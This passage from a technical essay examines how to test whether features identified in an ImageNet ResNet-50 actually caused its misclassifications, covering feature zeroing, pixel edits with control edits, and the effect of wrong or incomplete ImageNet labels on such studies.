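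Setting a feature to zero can correct an error that setting it to its average would not. In the teapot scene on plastic, "chessboard" scored 7, of which the squares feature contributed 4, and "teapot" scored 5. Setting the squares feature to zero lowers "chessboard" to 3, which corrects the answer. But if the feature averages 1.2 over ordinary photographs, setting it to that average still contributes 2.4, because its weight is 2. "Chessboard" then scores 5.4 and the error remains. Setting a standardised activation to zero sets the feature to its average, so it matters whether Wong and colleagues zeroed raw or standardised activations.

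Each activation in the last layer of a ResNet-50 is an average of numbers that cannot be negative, so zero means that the network did not detect the pattern anywhere in the image. But setting an activation to zero may still create a combination of activations that no photograph produces. For example, if a feature for squares and a feature for the edge of a board always rise together, zeroing only the squares feature leaves the edge feature active without it.

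Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily combining feature values from different inputs can produce a representation outside the natural range. Suppose the natural values of two features fill a circle of radius 1 around their average. Either feature can be 1 above its average, but not both at once. Taking the first value from one input and the second from another can produce a point $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$ from the centre, outside the circle. They prove that if the natural values form almost any shape other than a box aligned with the features, some mixture of this kind falls outside that shape.

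They also construct a small network in which this leads to a false conclusion. Inputs of class A activate one of two hidden units, and no natural input activates a third. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input of class B changes the network's answer to A, which appears to confirm how the network recognises class A. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the answer changes only because the intervention activates the third unit, which plays no part in how the network classifies natural inputs.

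A decision layer only adds up weighted activations. It has no hidden units that an unusual combination could switch on, so zeroing a deep feature reliably shows how that feature affects the layer's output. Zeroing the feature is less reliable for predicting what would happen if the pattern were missing from the photograph, because changing the photograph would alter other features too.

Changing a feature can still give results that make visual sense. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) changed features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of added network that Colin and colleagues used. When they turned down a feature that seemed to represent blue feathers on a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

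In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) argue that seeing a prediction change after altering a feature doesn't identify the visual property behind that feature. Two features can be active on the same patch of plumage, one for its colour and one for its texture. They therefore turn a feature up or down and decode the altered activations into an image to make the difference visible. They tested these images by asking a language model which of two new photographs activates a feature more. When the language model already had examples of strong and weak activation, the decoded images raised its accuracy by one to two percentage points on photographs of birds and cars, and made almost no difference on ImageNet. Because the test used a language model, it doesn't show whether the images would help people.

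### Adding a pattern to a photograph

Wong and colleagues also changed photographs, but used a standard ResNet-50 instead of the adversarially trained network from their misclassification study. They first looked for deep features that two classes share. For each feature, annotators saw three photographs from each class that strongly activate it, this time with the class names. The annotators described any pattern common to all six photographs and judged whether it was part of the objects or their surroundings. They linked "chainlink fence" to the class "ballplayer" and "water" to "snorkel", and judged both patterns to be part of the surroundings.

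The researchers then marked a region by hand in photographs of other classes and blended in a picture of the pattern from a web search. The model with the sparse decision layer classified photographs with an added fence as "ballplayer" and those with added water as "snorkel". The model with the dense layer sometimes did too.

They report that such edits worked consistently but show examples instead of giving a success rate. They do give a rate for a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, where an edit only swaps a word. Swaps guided by the features changed the label 73.1% of the time with a sparse layer and 52.2% with a dense one.

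The image edits show that a pattern in the pixels can push the model towards a class, which zeroing cannot show. But the pasted water also covers some of the old background, which may have contained evidence for the right answer. Pasting sand or grass over the same area would have measured this effect. The edits also create new errors, so they don't show whether water caused any particular error on an unedited photograph.

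### Removing the pattern that people recognised

To investigate an existing error, a researcher can take the suspected pattern out. Let $x$ be the misclassified photograph and $x'$ a copy without the pattern. The two quantities to compare are

$$f_i(x) - f_i(x') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big[s_p(x)-s_l(x)\big] - \big[s_p(x')-s_l(x')\big]$$

The drop in the feature's activation tests whether the pattern is present, and the drop in the predicted class's lead over the true class tests whether the pattern contributed to the error.

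The label-blind comparison includes neither measurement, so nobody checked whether the pattern people saw was the one that raised the feature.

Removing a pattern from the image can also reveal a cause that zeroing a feature misses. On polished wood, zeroing the squares feature lowered the "chessboard" score only from 10 to 6, still above "teapot" at 5. Suppose the feature for small upright objects on a flat surface also responds partly to the cloth. Using a plain cloth then lowers the squares feature from 2 to 0 and the upright-objects feature from 3 to 1. "Chessboard" now scores 4, so the model's output becomes "teapot". The error depended on the tablecloth's pattern, but not on the squares feature alone.

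Removing a feature cleanly from an image is difficult, and simple fills are unreliable. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) shows a bird whose outline remains visible after blurring, greying out or adding noise. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels biases predictions. With a vision transformer, a researcher can avoid this bias by dropping the affected patches, but a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs replacement pixels.

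Generative models can fill the gap more naturally. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) used one to erase objects from scenes and measured how the output of image models changed. The method worked well for medium-sized objects but poorly for large ones, because the generator had to fill in most of the picture. A tablecloth that fills half the photograph could cause the same problem.

*LINE* (2026) comes close to the test needed for the label-blind comparison, since it examines the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. It uses an image-editing model to remove a named concept from photographs that strongly activate a feature, then measures the activation again. Some edits failed to remove the concept, and the paper recommends checking edits by eye. For one feature, the removals mostly succeeded, but the activation rose on one of six photographs.

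The editing tool may itself lower activations. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found weaker activations in many hidden units for generated images than for real ones. A researcher therefore needs a control edit, which uses the same tool to replace something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a patch of wall behind the teapot. A fall in activation counts as evidence only if it is larger than the fall after the control edit.

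*Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares original photographs with copies that lack a chosen cue. It discards pairs in which the removal failed, changed much else in the image or left obvious traces. It also follows the cue through the classifier and finds that the cue's influence becomes less local and eventually hard to remove. This is a good reason to edit the pixels rather than a region of a later layer, where information about a tablecloth, for example, may already have spread to the region representing a teapot.

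### Where a feature appears and what drives it

Tomczyk and colleagues measured this spreading in part-based bird classifiers. They replaced the pixels of one part, such as a wing, left the rest of the photograph unchanged, and checked how much evidence the classifier still attributed to that part. Any evidence that came from the wing should have disappeared when its pixels were replaced.

The table shows the share that remained with three kinds of replacement, measured on 200 bird photographs.

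| Classifier | Average colour | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.7% | 86.6% | 75.9% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 66.0% | 108.4% | 62.5% |
| IsoPartFormer with full attention | 86.0% | 94.7% | 81.1% |
| IsoPartFormer | 5.9% | 18.8% | 6.2% |

In the five existing part-based and prototype-based transformers tested, 62% to 108% of the evidence credited to a part remained after the part was removed. A figure above 100% means that the evidence grew. In IsoPartFormer, little evidence remained, and it must come from the replacement pixels. When IsoPartFormer's parts were allowed to exchange information through attention, the mechanism by which transformers mix image regions, most of the evidence remained. Both versions used the same parts, so the difference is due to the mixing rather than to how the classifier divides up the bird.

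Tomczyk and colleagues also ran the classifiers with each part processed in isolation. ProtoViT's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, and PDiscoFormer's from 88.8% to 55.9%. They acknowledge that these drops overstate the problem, because the models had never seen isolated parts in training. After retraining under isolation, PDiscoFormer recovered to 85.1%, but ProtoViT reached only 15.4%.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a similar mismatch for individual features. They trained sparse autoencoders on a CLIP vision transformer and traced each activation back to the image patches that contributed to it. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. The patches that caused this activation showed spilled pills, and the feature responded only when the picture also included a frowning face.

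To check their tracing method, they started from a blank image and added patches from the original, beginning with those the method ranked most important. The feature's activation recovered faster this way than when they began with the patches where the feature was most active. However, when they inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand, the share that were clearly mismatched was very small in early layers and peaked at about 14% in a late one.

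These figures don't apply directly to the ResNet-50 in the label-blind comparison, because a convolutional network mixes neighbouring regions step by step, whereas a transformer can mix distant ones at once. But by its last layer, a convolutional network has also combined information from much of the image. Asking annotators to point to the pattern would therefore improve the study, but it wouldn't establish whether the pattern is present.

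### Combining the three tests

A study could test recognition, presence and use on the same photographs:

1. Draw errors at random, including errors that zeroing one feature doesn't repair. Otherwise the results cannot show whether people's matches have anything to do with use.
2. Run the label-blind comparison with a control feature matched on activation, and ask annotators to outline the pattern they matched.
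3. Replace the outlined pattern with something neutral, make a control edit elsewhere, and record the activation and all the class scores. The person making the edits should not know the classes either, or they may erase whatever suits the expected result.
4. On the original photograph, zero the feature and record both the answer and the lead.

In the table, "corrects" means that the true class becomes the answer. A dash means that there is no outlined pattern to remove.

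| People match the picture | Edit lowers the activation | Edit corrects the answer | Zeroing corrects the answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People recognised a pattern that raised the feature, and the error depended on both |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The error depended on the pattern, but through several features |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The feature was decisive, but the edit was incomplete or changed other evidence |
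| Yes | Yes | No | No | The pattern was present, but other evidence was enough for the error |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes or no | The pattern mattered through other features |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | People matched a lookalike, and something else raised the decisive feature |
| Yes | No | No | No | There is a resemblance and no evidence of presence or use |
| No | – | – | Yes | The model used a feature that people didn't recognise |
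| No | – | – | No | None of the three claims has support |

If neither the edit nor zeroing corrects the answer, the change in the lead shows whether the pattern contributed. A large fall suggests that several causes were each enough to produce the error, and the researcher can then zero features in pairs. When people don't recognise a decisive feature, covering one region of the photograph at a time may still reveal what raises its activation. This will fail if the feature responds to the absence of something, such as the snout in Hesse and colleagues' example.

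The first column works best for groups of photographs, where the researcher can compare the rate of matches with the rate for the control.

Without running a new study, researchers could estimate the share of lookalikes to within about ten percentage points by editing 100 of the photographs that annotators matched in 2021. Someone could inspect all 100 edits by eye.

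## Expert reviews of what the errors are

All the tests so far treat a mismatch with the dataset's label as a mistake by the model, but sometimes the label is wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph that ImageNet labels "pier", although it shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A model that answers "suspension bridge" is right, but the answer counts as an error. An annotator who sees a visualisation full of cables will easily match it to this photograph, because the bridge has cables.

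### Why the labels miss things

ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name and asked crowd workers to check the results. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* explains that the workers only confirmed that a picture contained an object of that class. They didn't know the other classes and were told to ignore other objects. A picture's label therefore depends on which search found it, so a photograph of a cluttered desk could be labeled "monitor", "mouse" or "desk". Workers could also easily confirm a wrong label if the object looked similar to the class they were checking.

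The same paper, which shares two authors with the label-blind comparison, measured how often this matters. Crowd workers found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of 10,000 photographs. In 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the labelled one.

### How many errors are correct answers

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed five crowd workers each photograph that a network had misclassified and asked whether the predicted class was relevant to it. At least four of the five said it was for 58% of ResNet-101's errors and 43% of the errors made by ResNet-18, which is smaller and less accurate. These figures are probably too high because the question is leading. A worker who is asked whether "malamute" is relevant to a photograph of a husky may well say yes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that when workers judge one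 class at a time, they accept some other class at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of photographs.

For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), five raters compared up to eight candidate labels side by side for each of 24,889 photographs on which the models and the official label didn't all agree. About 29% of these photographs showed several objects or had a label with a synonym elsewhere on the list. With the new labels, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 rose from 76.1% to 82.9%.

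Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) used labels from expert panels in *When does dough become a bagel?* and report accuracies of 76.0% and 84.8% for the same type of network. If the whole gain came from errors that the new labels count as correct, 29% of the network's errors were acceptable answers by the first count and 37% by the second. Both estimates are rough because the new labels cover only some of the photographs.

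Volkov and colleagues have since relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs. Their seven trained annotators, who were not experts on wildlife, drew a box around each ImageNet object that stood out at first glance. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show no ImageNet object. A third of the photographs show objects from several classes.

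Wrong labels are more common among errors than among photographs in general. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 28% of the photographs misclassified by one ResNet-50 had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. Guo also fitted a formula for the share of wrong labels, $\theta$, among the photographs a single model gets wrong:

$$\theta = 0.111\, e^{0.070} f^{\,-0.572}$$

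Here $f$ is the share of all photographs that the model gets wrong. The model in the label-blind comparison got 42% wrong, so the formula gives a $\theta$ of about 20%. That model was adversarially trained and had a sparse decision layer, so the formula may not fit it well.

A model can be wrong even when the official label is also wrong. When the official label was wrong but the photograph showed another ImageNet object, the ten models Volkov and colleagues tested named a correct class only 29% to 46% of the time. For the two-feature comparison, how often the predicted object is visible matters more than how often the label is wrong.

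The new labels aren't final either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators reconsidered single-object photographs on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of these cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. The annotators also saw model predictions while they worked, which may have made them more likely to call a model's answer correct. Guo reports that, for 14% of photographs, the relabellings by Beyer's and Volkov's teams disagree about whether the official label is right.

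### What the remaining errors are

Vasudevan and colleagues went furthest in explaining individual errors. Their panel of five reviewed 676 apparent errors that a large vision transformer made even when several labels were accepted per photograph. The panel decided that 298 of these (44%) were correct or unclear, or had a faulty label, and sorted the other 378 by type.

| Type of error | Photographs | Share |
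|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | 242 | 64.0% |
| A similar object that is not on ImageNet's list | 54 | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation, often with the surroundings | 52 | 13.8% |
| Unusual example of its class | 30 | 7.9% |

These shares describe one very accurate model and may not apply to a weaker ResNet-50. The third row also measures more than reliance on the background, because the panel included predictions that had nothing in common with the labelled object.

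In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote software to sort errors into the same types and ran it on 962 models. Missing labels for additional objects explained up to 60% of a model's original errors, and the share was larger for more accurate models. Among the remaining errors, confusion of similar classes explained up to 88% for animals and other organisms and up to 50% for man-made objects. Spurious correlations explained up to 15% for man-made objects in the best models.

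On the 378 errors above, the software's labels matched the panel's for 192 of the 242 confusions of similar classes, but for only 7 of the 52 spurious correlations. The software labels an error a spurious correlation if the predicted class often appears in photographs with a class that is really present, while the panel relied on its impression of the scene. Neither changed the photograph to test whether the surroundings had caused the error, so the figures for errors caused by the background are the least reliable.

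Training photographs can suggest why a model made an error. Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training photographs most similar to one that the transformer misclassified as "dishwasher". Eight showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view. The model may have learned to recognise dishwashers partly by dirty dishes, and anyone could connect that pattern to a photograph of a full sink.

### How each type would look in the two-feature comparison

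Nobody has reported the results of the label-blind comparison by type of error, but we can work out roughly what to expect.

| Type of error | True-class feature | Predicted-class feature | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, right prediction (a bridge labelled "pier") | Matches poorly | Matches the main object | Predicted-class feature |
| Several objects (a teapot beside a chessboard) | Matches one object | Matches the other | The more prominent object |
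| Similar classes (two dog breeds) | Matches the colour or shape | Matches much the same colour or shape | Nearly even, or the clearer picture |
| Object not on the list (a chinchilla, labelled "syringe" and classified as "hamster") | Matches the syringe, if visible | Matches the chinchilla | The more prominent object |
| Reliance on surroundings (a desk with a monitor, classified as "desktop computer") | Matches the labelled object | Matches the rest of the scene | Usually the true-class feature |
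| Unusual example (a stove that looks like a hamper) | Matches poorly | Matches the object's shape | Predicted-class feature |

When an image is mislabeled or contains extra objects, annotators can prefer the predicted-class feature without having spotted any misleading evidence. People who say that a tablecloth fooled a classifier usually mean that it relied on the background, but annotators might well prefer the predicted-class feature least often for this type of error, because they tend to look at the main object.

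The study selected photographs in which zeroing one feature restores the dataset's label, which probably changed the mix of errors. The label is easier to restore when the labelled class was already a close second, as it often will be when both objects are visible or the two classes look alike. Photographs whose label fits nothing in the picture would be selected less often.

### How much of the 60% visible objects could explain

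Suppose that the predicted object is visible in a share $s$ of the photographs and that annotators prefer the predicted-class feature for a share $r$ of those. The rate $q$ on the remaining photographs must then satisfy

$$0.60 = s\,r + (1-s)\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.60 - s\,r}{1-s}$$

Only the 60% was measured in the label-blind comparison. Nobody has measured $s$ or $r$ for its photographs, so the table uses several values of $s$ and an assumed $r$ of 0.95, which means that annotators nearly always prefer the predicted-class feature when its object is visible.

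| Assumed share with the predicted object visible | Rate on the remaining photographs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 51% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 25% |

The estimates for a standard ResNet-50 suggest that 30% to 40% of misclassified photographs show the predicted object. The study's model was less accurate, which suggests a lower share, but the selection of photographs may have raised it. If the share was 30% or 40%, annotators would have preferred the true-class feature for most of the photographs without the predicted object, and the overall majority for the predicted-class feature would come entirely from photographs where that object was visible.

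Even so, the remaining rate would be well above the random control feature's 11%. It would fall to 11% only if the predicted object were visible in about 58% of the photographs, which is as high as Stock and Cisse's generous count for the much more accurate ResNet-101. The share would have to be even higher if the control's rate on correctly labelled photographs is below 11%, as it probably is, because the true-class feature fits those photographs better. Visible objects could therefore account for most of the gap between the predicted-class feature and the control, but probably not all of it.

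The assumption of 95% also favours this sceptical reading. When a teapot and a chessboard are both in plain view, some annotators will choose the teapot. If 40% of the photographs show the predicted class's object, and annotators prefer the predicted-class feature for 70% of those rather than 95%, the rate on the rest is 53% rather than 37%.

### When the feature did its job

Even when an image's label is wrong, a feature can be present in the image and the model can use it. In the bridge photograph, the cables can be visible, raise the feature's activation and decide the model's answer. But if the label is wrong and the model's answer is correct, people who recognised the cables found good evidence for a correct answer. The study would then show that people can identify what a model relied on, but not that they can identify what misled it.

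When a photograph of a suspension bridge is mislabelled "pier", setting the cable feature to zero may change the model's answer from "suspension bridge" to "pier". This counts as a repair, even though the new answer is wrong. Wong and colleagues would call the feature "problematic", and an engineer who removed it for that reason would make the model worse.

The presence of an object in an image also does not prove that the feature responded to it. If a chequered tablecloth under a chessboard supplied most of the activation, the model's answer would be defensible but based on the wrong part of the scene.

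### Sorting the photographs first

Researchers could do much of the sorting without new annotators, because the photographs in the label-blind comparison appear to come from ImageNet's validation set, all of which Volkov and colleagues have relabelled. With the original records, researchers could check whether each photograph shows the predicted object, the labelled object, both or neither. They should put photographs on which the two relabellings disagree in a separate group.

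Researchers could use software like that of Peychev and colleagues to identify errors in which a model confuses similar classes, since it agrees reasonably well with experts on these. They should not use it to decide which errors come from the background. To determine that, they have to replace the background and run the model again.

People would still need to review the uncertain cases. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) describes a suitable design, though its results are pending. Two reviewers will judge 200 persistent errors, drawn from 18 groups so that the sample covers different conditions. They will see the model's answer but not which model gave it or how earlier annotators labelled the photograph. In a two-feature study, the reviewers also shouldn't know which feature the annotators preferred, because they might sort the photographs to match that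 preference.

The study would report the rates for the predicted-class feature and the control separately for each type of error. This needs a larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more of the rare types. If 5% of the about 650 photographs shown with the predicted-class feature were background errors, a 60% rate among them would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

The most informative group would be correctly labelled photographs that show one ImageNet object and nothing resembling the predicted class. If annotators still chose the predicted-class feature far more often than an activation-matched control, recognising the predicted object could not explain their choices. Such photographs may be scarce among the hardest errors. Guo selected 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers had misclassified, and only 444 of them had the labelled class marked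 as the only one present in both relabellings. Such photographs should make up a larger share of a single, weaker model's errors.

A sample of only official errors also leaves out mistakes that the dataset counts as correct. For about 5% of all the photographs that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, the strong classifier EfficientNetV2-XL gave the official label even though the annotators had found only other ImageNet objects. Some of these answers may also rest on misleading features, and researchers could include them by defining errors with the new labels.
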